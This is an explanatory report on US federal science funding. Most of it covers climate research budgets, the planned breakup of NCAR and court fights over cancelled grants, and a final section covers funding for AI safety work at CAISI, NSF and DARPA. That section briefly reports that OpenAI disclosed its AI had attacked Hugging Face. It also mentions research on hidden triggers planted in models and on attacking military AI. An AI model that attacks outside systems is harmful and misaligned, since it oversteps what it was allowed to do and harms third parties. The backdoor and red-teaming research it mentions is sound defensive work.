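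The argument about scenarios also came too late to explain the shutdown. The administration dismissed the authors more than a year before it proposed the amendment, and they could have dealt with the scenarios in the new report. Project 2025, a conservative plan for a new administration, suggests an earlier and more convincing motive. Russell Vought, now the White House budget director, wrote a chapter that discussed dismantling federal climate programmes. According to Waldman, one aim was to give more weight to the benefits of climate change when the government fought over regulations in court. The same connection between research and regulation made climate science a target in the 1990s.

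Some of the dismissed authors have continued their work outside government. *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States*, published in the journal *Earth's Future* in September 2026, draws on their expertise to identify research that future assessments could use. It does not replace the official reports, which city planners and emergency managers used for detailed information about their own regions.

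### Money held up after enactment

The administration has also withheld or delayed money that Congress had already provided. In March 2025 the White House cancelled $234 million for construction at NSF, saying that Congress had wrongly classified it as emergency spending. Senior Senate appropriators argued that the cancellation was illegal. The money was for research facilities in general, so the cut did not target climate science specifically.

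In February 2026, a few weeks after the FY2026 law passed, NASA paused new spending on 17 science projects while it waited for guidance from OMB, according to AIP's *The Week of Feb 16, 2026* (2026). Earth science projects on the list included GRACE Follow-On, a pair of satellites that track ice and groundwater by measuring small changes in gravity. The list also included Earth System Explorers, a programme of new missions that NASA had said two weeks earlier was going ahead.

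A short pause is not necessarily an illegal impoundment, because agencies must wait for OMB to release their money. OMB eventually released roughly what Congress had provided for NASA Science, but the total does not show how long each project waited. A mission can lose engineers and miss deadlines even if all its money arrives before the end of the year.

House Science Committee Democrats say NASA treated the FY2026 budget request as law, which NASA's leaders deny. Their clearest example comes from aviation. They say NASA began closing a project on electric aircraft engines the day the request came out in May 2025, then had to revive it after Congress funded it. Because of the disruption, only one of two planned aircraft will fly, according to AIP's *The Week of April 20, 2026* (2026). If the account is right, a budget request with no legal force did damage that a later appropriation could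 not fully repair.

Both agencies also lost many employees. NOAA dismissed several hundred probationary workers in early 2025, and by July about 3,900 NASA employees, around a fifth of the workforce, had agreed to leave. These totals include people in all kinds of jobs, so they do not show how many climate scientists left.

NASA also closed the New York office of the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, its best-known climate laboratory, in April 2025. Congress later told the agency to let the institute's staff keep working with as little disruption as possible and to consider a new site nearby. Democrats said NASA had begun plans to shut half of Goddard's main campus in Maryland by March 2026. NASA denied that it was dismantling the centre and said limited budgets had forced it to use its buildings more efficiently.

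Congress may try to close some of these routes in the FY2027 bills. Murray and Rosa DeLauro, who is due to lead the House Appropriations Committee, will probably demand limits on "pocket rescissions", according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). In a pocket rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress has to decide. Murray and DeLauro consider this illegal.

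### Cancelled grants and the University of California case

Agencies cancelled many research grants in 2025. Some searched applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change" and then ended the grants that contained them, according to lawyers for the University of California quoted in CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The administration said the projects no longer matched its priorities.

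The search terms caught some odd projects. One that lost its NSF grant was a study of the "diversity" of leaves and aquatic insects, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

Six University of California researchers sued over ended grants, and in June 2025 Rita Lin, a federal district judge, ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to researchers across the university. The federal appeals court for the western states largely upheld her order in May 2026. It found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the views the grants seemed to express. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal.

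Reported totals vary widely because they count different things. CalMatters says the administration ended more than $900 million in grants to University of California researchers between January and July 2025, and that courts restored almost all of it. The Supreme Court appeal concerned only grants from NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth about $150 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump's plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026). The government said about $59 million of this was still unspent. All these totals include history, medicine and other subjects, so none measures the loss to climate research.

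The administration argued that elected officials must be free to decide what research taxpayers support. The appeals court agreed that the government may choose which programmes to fund, but ruled that it may not punish individual researchers within an existing programme for their viewpoint.

That distinction limits how much the case protects climate research. An agency that stopped inviting proposals on climate change would probably have a stronger legal defense than one that cancelled grants because of a word search. The Supreme Court has also said in other cases that most disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, where researchers can seek money but will find it harder to get a project reinstated. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the California appeal does not bind courts in other parts of the country.

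### The plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, builds weather and climate models that scientists use around the world. NSF funds it, and the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, a consortium of universities, runs it. In December 2025 the White House announced that it would break up the centre. Vought called NCAR a major source of climate alarmism and said that essential work, including weather research, would move elsewhere.

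NCAR's supporters also suspected other motives. Inside Climate News linked the plan to a wider dispute between Trump and Colorado. If that dispute played a part, NCAR was targeted partly because of its location, and a less controversial research programme might not have saved it.

Congress did not protect NCAR. Colorado's two Democratic senators blocked a package of spending bills that December to demand full funding for the centre. Joe Neguse, who represents Boulder in the House, then proposed an amendment to the January bill to keep the centre running, but the House Rules Committee rejected it. In the report accompanying the law, Congress only asked NSF to explain how it planned to manage its research centres. NCAR depends on NSF's wider budget, so Congress could keep that budget nearly level without protecting the centre.

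In February 2026, NSF told NCAR's director that it planned to hand the centre's supercomputing site in Wyoming to the University of Wyoming or another manager. The deadline for proposals about such transfers was still weeks away, according to a lawsuit that NCAR's operator filed in March against NSF and the White House. AIP's *The Week of March 23, 2026* (2026) summarizes the complaint. If the dates are correct, NSF had decided at least part of the outcome before it finished collecting proposals.

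In early June a federal judge temporarily barred the Trump administration from dismantling a weather research centre (Waldman, 2026, *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center*). Waldman warned that the damage might already have been done. Scientists at the centre had spent months unsure whether they would keep their jobs.

On 20 August, a large environmental group filed a second federal lawsuit, calling the closure of NCAR unlawful and politically motivated, according to SEJ's *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center* (2026). Even if the courts stop the closure, NCAR will have to replace any scientists who have left.

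## How much of the budget instability was due to party?

Party conflict explains much of how large the cuts proposed by presidents and House committees were, but little of the change in what Congress finally provided. Since 2013, NASA's Earth science budget has been steadier than its budget for planetary science, which has supporters in both parties. Party conflict probably did more harm by holding back growth, delaying work and driving out staff than by making the final budgets unstable.

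### Did the money itself swing?

A simple measure of instability is how much the final budget changes, up or down, from one year to the next. The Congressional Research Service has published budget figures for NASA's main fields of science from FY2013 to FY2026. These figures reflect transfers NASA made between programmes after Congress acted, so they differ slightly from the amounts in the laws. They are not adjusted for inflation.

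Over those years, NASA's Earth science budget changed by an average of about 3 per cent a year. It fell four times, never by much more than 2 per cent. The largest change was a 10 per cent rise in FY2014, which was partly a recovery from the previous year's automatic cuts.

Planetary science's budget changed by about 10 per cent a year on average. Most of those changes were increases, which do less harm than cuts. But in FY2024 the field lost 14 per cent of its budget, a far larger cut than Earth science had in any of these years. President Biden had asked for more planetary science money that year, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a field can lose a lot of money without a president trying to cut its budget.

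The Earth science budget was steady partly because it grew slowly. It rose by 30 per cent between FY2013 and FY2026, probably less than inflation, while planetary science roughly doubled. Earth science's share of NASA's science budget fell from 35 to 30 per cent. If it had kept its old share, it would have had about $360 million more in FY2026.

Party conflict may have caused some of that loss, because supporters who are resisting a cut are in a poor position to ask for an increase. But NASA's astrophysics budget, including the James Webb Space Telescope, grew by only about 28 per cent over the same period without any comparable dispute, so planetary science may instead have done unusually well.

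### How much of each proposed cut did Congress make?

The yearly change doesn't measure how serious the threats were. One helpful measure is the cut Congress enacted divided by the proposed cut, with both calculated from the previous year's level.

For FY2026, the president proposed cutting NASA Science by $3,426 million, from $7,334 million to $3,908 million. Congress cut it by $84 million, to $7,250 million, which is about 2.5 per cent of the proposed cut. Even that may be too high, because the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress also agreed to move a programme of commercial deliveries to the Moon out of NASA Science, so some or all of the $84 million was a transfer.

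The same calculation is possible for Earth science in every year since FY2018 in which a president asked for a cut and Congress finished appropriations. The letters show which party controlled the House.

| Earth science, millions of dollars | Previous level | Request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted | Share of requested cut enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2018 | 1,921 | 1,754 | 1,704 (R) | 1,921 | 1,921 | 0% |
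| FY2019 | 1,921 | 1,784 | 1,900 (R) | 1,931 | 1,931 | None; budget rose |
| FY2020 | 1,931 | 1,780 | 2,023 (D) | 1,945 | 1,972 | None; budget rose |
| FY2021 | 1,972 | 1,768 | 2,022 (D) | 1,984 | 2,000 | None; budget rose |
| FY2026 | 2,195 | 1,036 | 1,325 (R) | 2,166 | 2,153 | 3.6% |

The previous level for FY2026 comes from NASA's own spending plan, because the stopgap law for FY2025 did not set an Earth science figure.

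Party made a clear difference in the House. For FY2018, the Republican House committee proposed a larger cut than President Trump had, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Its FY2019 bill proposed a much smaller cut. After Democrats won the House, House bills for FY2020 and FY2021 proposed increases.

Republicans also controlled the Senate when it wrote all five of its bills in the table, but it never proposed cutting Earth science by much more than 1 per cent. The final figure was always within 1.5 per cent of the Senate's.

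For FY1996, House appropriators proposed cutting $338.6 million from Mission to Planet Earth, and negotiators agreed to cut $81.1 million, or 24 per cent of that amount. This share is much higher than in any year in the table.

When Congress enacts only a small share of a requested cut, it can look more generous than it was, because almost any outcome is better than an extreme request. A president who expects to be refused may also ask for a larger cut than he wants. Congress made none of the 9 per cent cut requested for FY2018 and a small part of the 53 per cent cut requested for FY2026. Those low shares don't show that it was nearly as generous in FY2026, when Earth science did worse in dollars.

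Congress also shrank proposed increases. For FY2022, Biden requested $250 million more for Earth science and the House committee agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the budget rose by about $61 million, a quarter of the request. For FY2024 he requested another $278 million, but the law kept funding level. NOAA's funding also varied less than its requests. Between FY2018 and FY2027, requests for its two main accounts ranged from $4.8 billion to $7.2 billion, while Congress provided between $5.5 billion and $6.7 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026).

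### What does the House bill for FY2027 predict?

The House committee's bill for FY2027 would make 37 per cent of the president's proposed cut to NASA Science overall, but that share varies widely by field. The House figures below come from *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*, an article on the news site SpacePolicyOnline.

| Millions of dollars | FY2026 level | FY2027 request | House committee | Share of proposed cut in House bill |
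|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science | 2,153 | 1,021 | 1,325 | 73% |
| Heliophysics (study of the Sun) | 875 | 420 | 625 | 55% |
| Biological and physical sciences | 86 | 25 | 65 | 34% |
| Astrophysics | 1,595 | 552 | 1,485 | 11% |
| Planetary science | 2,541 | 1,876 | 2,500 | 6% |
| All NASA Science | 7,250 | 3,894 | 6,000 | 37% |

Heliophysics would lose 29 per cent of its budget, not far short of Earth science's 38 per cent, though neither party campaigns against studying the Sun. Hostility to climate research is therefore an obvious explanation for the 73 per cent but can't explain the heliophysics cut. The committee noted that NASA was redesigning a major heliophysics mission, which may account for part of the reduction. It also named many planetary and astrophysics missions that it wanted to protect, including a Mars helicopter and the Hubble telescope, and fields without such protected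 missions were easier to cut.

The bill is a poor guide to the final law. House appropriators proposed exactly the same amount for each of these fields a year earlier, in their FY2026 bill. That bill would have made 75 per cent of the proposed Earth science cut, but the final law made 3.6 per cent of it. The Senate's draft for FY2027 would raise NASA Science slightly.

### How fast has climate research grown?

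The government-wide crosscut covers more climate research than NASA's budget does, although it depends on what each agency chooses to report. Its total rose by 17 per cent after inflation between FY2000 and FY2020, or less than 1 per cent a year. NASA's contribution was about $1.6 billion in 2023 dollars in both years, so other agencies supplied nearly all the growth.

The total then jumped by 59 per cent from FY2020 to FY2023, but much of this looks like relabelling. The National Science Foundation and the Interior Department together account for 64 per cent of the increase in FY2021 and half of the three-year increase. Without those two, the three-year rise is 33 per cent. The Department of Health and Human Services had a similar jump later, from $30 million in FY2022 to $187 million in FY2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Without all three, the three-year rise is 26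 per cent.

These calculations can't distinguish new research from existing research that was newly counted. Some of the money at the three agencies may have been new, and other agencies may have changed their counting too. NASA's reported contribution rose by 11 per cent after inflation from FY2020 to FY2023, but its Earth science budget rose by only about 10 per cent before inflation. NASA therefore probably also counted more of its existing work, or moved money towards projects that qualified.

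Funding probably grew slowly for two decades and then rose more substantially, though by much less than 59 per cent. The slow growth was interrupted midway, when reported funding fell by a quarter in the three years after FY2003.

### Could something other than party explain the cuts?

Members of Congress who voted to cut climate research often said they were reducing the deficit. General spending limits certainly affected its funding. NASA's Earth science budget fell from about $1.76 billion in FY2012 to $1.66 billion in FY2013, when automatic cuts applied to most federal programmes, not just climate research. That fall of about 6 per cent is larger than any since.

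Concern about the deficit does not easily explain the House bill for FY2017. The bill would have cut Earth science by $231 million and raised planetary science by $215 million, leaving NASA's science budget almost unchanged, according to AIP's *FY17 Appropriations Bills*. House appropriators had made a similar shift in 1995, taking money from Mission to Planet Earth. Such shifts don't reduce the deficit, so these members must have wanted less Earth science or more of something else.

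Competition from human spaceflight explains some of the fights better than party does. In 1991 many Democrats voted for the space station amendment that took money from Mission to Planet Earth. The House bill for FY2027 also keeps NASA's total budget level while favouring human exploration over science, even though Congress had already given NASA about $10 billion extra in 2025, mostly for exploration. This competition explains why House members wanted savings from science, but not why they would take two thirds of those savings from Earth science, which has less than a third of the science budget.

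Budgets also rise and fall with satellite construction, because spending on a mission grows while engineers build it and shrinks as they finish, even without political opposition. The budget line for the James Webb telescope fell from $658 million in FY2014 to $305 million in FY2019 as construction neared its end. The steep decline in NASA's Earth science budget under President George W. Bush likewise coincided with the completion of the main Earth Observing System satellites, though NASA had also planned too few replacements.

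The annual budget process is risky for large projects in every field. Particle physicists, whose work rarely divides the parties, complain that Congress or an agency can cut a large experiment's funding at any time. *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* (2022), part of a planning exercise for American particle physics, contrasts this with European systems that can guarantee funding for several years. Climate research funding would therefore have been somewhat unstable even if both parties had supported the research.

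Given these causes, party played a smaller but real role in the instability. Its effect is clearest in the House, where the treatment of Earth science depended on which party was in control, and weakest in final budgets, where general spending limits and construction schedules explain some of the largest changes.

### Do Republicans spend less on science?

*Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States* (Furnas, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that science gets more funding under Democrats, using data on 171 budget accounts at 27 agencies from 1980 to 2020. It compared years in which different parties controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, adjusting for the size of the total federal budget.

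They found instead that each account received about $150 million more a year, on average, when Republicans controlled the House, and about $100 million more under a Republican president. Control of the Senate made no clear difference.

The result is less solid than those averages suggest. When the researchers also adjusted for the deficit, unemployment and other conditions, the differences stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. Party control also changes rarely, so 40 years provide few separate comparisons. Furnas and colleagues warn against treating party control as a proven cause.

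The study's definition of science is very broad. It includes military development programmes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and policy evaluation by the Congressional Budget Office. The study also excludes emergency and one-off spending, such as the 2009 stimulus, which Democrats used to fund research. That is reasonable for a study of routine budgets, but it probably makes Democrats look less generous than they were.

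The study provides little evidence about climate research in particular. NASA's science account combines Earth science with planetary science, so moving money between the two doesn't change the total. The closest result is that the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, received less money in its science accounts under Republican presidents. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 4.9 per cent of the time. The researchers tested about ten agencies against three institutions, so one or two results that strong would probably occur by chance.

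They also examined grants from 103 federal funders between 1952 and 2019. The shares going to Earth sciences, environmental sciences and other broad fields stayed much the same whichever party controlled Congress. This suggests that peer review, in which scientists judge each other's proposals, kept party politics out of most grant decisions. The data end before the administration cancelled grants in 2025, and would not show a shift from climate to geology within Earth sciences.

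Even if the parties spend similar amounts, they may rely on different science. The Conversation's *Federal funding for major science agencies is at a 25-year low* reports that only 5 per cent of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees were cited under both Democratic and Republican control. Committees under Democratic control were almost twice as likely to cite technical research.

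In Kellogg Insight's *Which Political Party Provides More Funding for Science?* (2025), Furnas called the first half of 2025 "a really strong break" from Republican support for science. Congress then rejected most of the cuts Trump had proposed. In *The Republicans Made Peace With Science*, Furnas and Wang (2026) argued that Republican legislators had behaved much more as the historical data predicted than as Trump had asked, noting that the National Science Foundation lost 3.4 per cent of its budget instead of the proposed 57 per cent.

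Furnas and Wang advise scientists to concentrate on Republican appropriators, especially in the House, where they say the funding decisions happen. That advice may suit medical research, but it fits climate research poorly, because House Republicans proposed most of the Earth science cut for FY2026 and the Senate's figure prevailed.

### What protected climate research?

The Senate's 60-vote rule, which usually forces the majority to seek votes from the other party, did much to keep proposed cuts out of the final law. A House majority can pass a bill alone, and its members can propose cuts they know the Senate will remove. The FY2026 law passed the Senate by 82 votes to 15, with support from 46 Republicans and 35 Democrats, according to *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026).

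Senators' own preferences mattered too. The 60-vote rule forced them to compromise before passing a law, but Republican committee leaders had already chosen to protect Earth science in their first drafts. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) quoted Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, defending research as "necessary to maintain U.S. competitiveness".

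Compromise is also easier when the total is growing. According to AIP's FYI, in FY2018 the Senate wanted to keep Earth science level and cut planetary science sharply, while the House preferred the reverse. NASA's science budget rose by 8 per cent, so negotiators could keep Earth science level and still give planetary science 21 per cent more. In 1991 and 1995, when NASA's total was tight, one programme's gain had to come from another.

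Weather forecasting also helped protect NOAA from cuts, because voters in both parties want storm warnings. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, Senate Republicans described the $6.2 billion for NOAA in their FY2027 bill as money for "thriving fisheries and first-in-class weather forecasting". According to Gerard, the draft bill also includes $12 million for tornado research and would keep regional climate centres that the administration wants to end.

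NOAA's laboratories and their university partners also bring jobs to particular districts, which probably helps explain why the House bill for FY2027 treats NOAA Research better than NASA Earth science. The bill would cut NOAA Research, which the president wanted to abolish, by only 2 per cent, and NASA Earth science by 38 per cent. House appropriators also told NOAA not to close its laboratories. Even so, the Congressional Research Service reports that Democrats on the committee objected to cuts to NOAA's climate laboratories and climate grants. NOAA Research's connection to weather protects the office as a whole better than it protects the office's climate work.

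Local support does not protect research funding when the locality lacks influence with the party in power. Republicans blocked an amendment by Colorado's two Democratic senators to protect the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and the FY2026 bill passed easily without the two senators' votes.

### What do the totals leave out?

Requiring the parties to agree protects budgets but also delays them. After the year-long stopgap for FY2025, FY2026 began with a 43-day shutdown, and Trump signed the law funding NASA and NOAA on 23 January 2026, almost four months late.

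Until then, managers had to plan for very different outcomes. The official proposals for Earth science in FY2026 ranged from $1,036 million to $2,166 million, a gap equal to about half of the final budget. In each year from FY2018 to FY2021, the gap had been 8 to 13 per cent. A manager who doesn't know whether a mission will survive may delay a contract or leave a job unfilled, and money that arrives later can't make up for the lost months.

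Final budgets can also differ from the amount Congress enacted, and the enacted share does not capture these changes. Congress gave Earth science $2,195 million for FY2024, but later NASA figures put the year's budget at $2,139 million. The $56 million difference is larger than the $42 million cut for FY2026. It is not evidence of a hidden attack on Earth science, because agencies often move money between programmes for ordinary reasons.

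NOAA's annual funding stayed almost level between FY2024 and FY2026, but its staff under its two main accounts fell by about a tenth, from the equivalent of more than 12,200 full-time employees to just over 11,000. The administration wants to remove about 1,500 more positions. The Congressional Research Service says the effect on NOAA's work remains unclear. Experienced people are slow to replace, particularly in small teams that maintain one instrument or model. NOAA's extra money from the 2021 infrastructure law and the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act will also run out after FY2026, without any vote to cut it.

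Gaps in observations may be the most lasting harm from budget instability, because later funding can't recover the missed measurements. Scientists usually need to run an old satellite alongside its replacement for a while so they can correct for differences between the instruments. If the old one fails before they can do this, they may be unable to tell a small change in the climate from a change of instrument. Such gaps need not come from party conflict. In the 2000s, managers dropped a climate instrument from the polar weather satellites because of cost overruns.

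## Who pays for AI safety research in the United States?

AI companies and private donors probably pay for most of the AI safety research in the United States. The federal government pays for a much smaller part, including a testing office that gets about $10 million a year. Congress controls only the federal part, so a partisan budget fight would not affect most of the field's funding. It could still lead to the testing office closing or university researchers losing grants.

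AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), testing what systems can do, and protecting against misuse.

### Company and philanthropic money

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ many safety researchers and have the computing power the work requires. They rarely say how much they spend on safety. Their figures would be hard to compare anyway, because much of the work also has a commercial purpose. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count all of that training as safety research or none of it.

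Company commitments can also change quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in charge of that research in May 2024.

Donations are easier to trace because large foundations often publish their grants. The biggest donor has been Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited applications for about $40 million in technical safety research. Informal estimates put all philanthropic spending on AI safety at very roughly $100 million in 2024, and the total has probably grown since. Estimates differ partly because some include policy campaigns and training courses while others count only technical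 research. The estimates also include grants to researchers outside the United States.

### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The main federal office for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that directed NIST to develop guidelines and tests for advanced AI, and the Commerce Department announced the institute within days.

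President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it its present name and redirected it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and help American companies compete.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) cites two people familiar with the office who say that, despite its new name, it still tests and studies advanced models as it did under Biden. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI.

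The administration has interfered with CAISI in other ways, according to Transformer. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took a description of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so it has a stake in AI safety policy. But if Transformer's account is right, the administration curbed CAISI's work without changing its budget.

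CAISI also has little formal power. AI companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and neither they nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings.

### How much does CAISI get?

CAISI received $10 million in FY2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions Congress issued with the FY2026 law. They give NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and let it spend "up to" $10 million of that on CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still follow the instructions, as long as it spent at least $55 million on AI research overall.

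Other sources give slightly different amounts. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing budget at $11 million and all of NIST's AI work at $56 million. Transformer says CAISI has about $15 million this year because it also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies upgrade their computer systems. By that count, about a third of CAISI's budget is temporary.

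The money Congress provides can also take time to reach researchers. NIST reports that it had $51 million for AI in FY2025 but committed only $38 million of it that year. It planned to commit about $70 million in FY2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, so it seems to have carried most of the unspent money forward. NIST had 81 AI positions in FY2025 but employed the equivalent of 67 full-time people. Unfilled jobs alone would have left some money unspent, so the delay need not have been political.

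Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding of CAISI, its US counterpart, and more than three times the staff. In the reports published with their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have found problems that the companies did not publish.

Federal agencies reported about $4.2 billion of climate and other global change research for FY2023, over 400 times what CAISI received in FY2026. NOAA's climate research alone received $224 million in FY2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. NASA's Carbon Monitoring System is closer to CAISI in size, and its closure to new projects in 2018 suggests that a budget as small as CAISI's can still be attacked.

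### Trump's request for a larger CAISI

For FY2027 the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for quick tests of new American and foreign models for security weaknesses and for dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, including work on "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, probably because it assigns CAISI the whole increase for NIST's AI work, including about $1 million for inflation.

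AI was the only field of NIST's laboratory research for which the administration sought more money. It asked for 32 per cent less for quantum science and 35 per cent less for biotechnology, measured against budgets that already allowed for inflation. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the proposed cut to NIST as a whole at 54 per cent. The cut would be about 28 per cent excluding one-off local projects that members of Congress had added. The administration also wanted to close NOAA's research office, so its support for CAISI does not come from a general wish to spend more on science.

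The larger budget would add 34 positions, including AI researchers and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST expects to pay most of the technical staff between about $144,000 and $169,000 a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in private companies, FedScoop reported. He suggested recruiting them to work in government for limited periods.

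In its April request, NIST set a target of eight published evaluations in 2027 if Congress approved the increase, and four if it did not. Two months later, the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing any. If that ban stays in place, a larger budget could still fund more tests, but the public and outside researchers would not see the results.

Congress has not settled the amount. Gates and Szakal report that House appropriators proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI. That is slightly less than the president requested and 14 per cent less than in FY2026. Their summary of the House bill gives no separate figure for CAISI. To provide the full increase, the House would have to take money from other laboratory work.

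The Senate Appropriations Committee supports AI research at both NIST and NSF in the statement accompanying its November draft bill, but it has not yet voted on the bill. In the meantime, a stopgap law would normally keep CAISI's funding near its FY2026 level, even though the president wants to spend more.

In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organizations also wrote to House appropriators to ask for more funding. The signatories included AI safety groups, two universities and the software company Workday. Their letter mentioned protecting the public from harm, but most of it argued that better standards and tests would help the United States compete and carry out Trump's AI plan.

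### University and military research

The National Science Foundation pays for AI safety research through grants to universities. Its clearest commitment was the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which it launched in 2023 with Open Philanthropy. The programme had about $20 million for research on AI systems that engineers could show to be safe with high confidence, and its first awards totalled $10.9 million. Because Open Philanthropy supplied part of the money, anyone adding up federal and philanthropic spending could easily count that part twice.

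Other relevant NSF grants come from its general computer science budget, so no single budget line shows how much NSF spends on AI safety. A cut to NSF could therefore hurt AI safety even if no legislator intended it. NSF was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information science in FY2024, according to the House Science Committee.

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for FY2026. For FY2027, the president requested about $4 billion, and the House bill would provide $7 billion, about 20 per cent less than in FY2026, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). COSSA, which lobbies for social science, says the president also proposed ending NSF's division for social, behavioural and economic research. The House bill neither supports nor rejects that plan. If Congress agreed to it, studies of how people use and trust AI could lose funding.

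University researchers also need computers that few universities can afford. For FY2026, Congress gave $30 million to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which lends researchers computing power and data. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, wants to make the resource permanent. He warned that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The resource supports all kinds of AI research, so its budget does not measure safety spending.

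The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called GARD on protecting AI systems from images and other inputs designed to fool them. A newer DARPA programme, SABER, pays for teams that attack military AI systems to find their weaknesses. The intelligence agencies' research arm has also funded TrojAI, which looks for hidden triggers that an attacker might plant in a model. These programmes mainly aim to make AI dependable for military and intelligence use, but civilian safety researchers work on many of the same problems. How much of this work counts as AI safety is a matter of judgement, and a broad definition could make federal spending on AI safety look several times larger.

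DARPA gets its money from the annual defence appropriations bill, so a dispute over the CJS bill could hold up funding for CAISI and NSF without affecting military research on AI.

### The bill to establish CAISI in law

The executive branch created CAISI, and no law requires an administration to keep it. Members of both parties have introduced bills that would change this. In February 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. It would require NIST to have such a centre and would list the centre's duties, including testing AI systems and examining safeguards against their use in making weapons. Companies would still take part voluntarily.

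The House version has moved further. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Obernolte. The bill would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for it from FY2027 to FY2032. The committee also added several duties that Democrats proposed, including developing standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and tracking how far AI can do AI research by itself. Another amendment added research on explaining how AI systems reach their results.

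Obernolte considered $20 million too little. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said he supported a higher amount but did not want it to endanger the bill, Roll Call reported.

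Transformer's sources gave a different explanation. They said a House rule kept the bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by appropriators, currently $20 million, and that this blocked amendments for more money before anyone could formally introduce them. That last claim appears to be wrong, because the committee's record lists Obernolte's amendment as offered and withdrawn. The ceiling may still explain why he withdrew it.

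| CAISI funding | Millions of dollars a year | Provides money? |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations, FY2024 to FY2026 | 10 | Yes |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | About 5 | Yes, for two years |
| President's request, FY2027 | 27 | No |
| House authorization bill, FY2027 to FY2032 | 20 | No |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 100 | No |

The president's FY2027 request for CAISI is $27 million, compared with $20 million in the House bill. Congress can appropriate more than it has authorized, but members who want to hold down spending could cite the lower figure to argue against the full request.

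Support for a larger budget grew in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte told Kratsios at the House hearing that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was, and that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources but did not endorse a figure.

The CAISI bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft would also have blocked many state AI laws, which most Democrats opposed in that form. Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills so the committee could approve the CAISI bill without settling that dispute. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.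 Obernolte said he might recombine them for a vote in December, which could revive the dispute over state laws.

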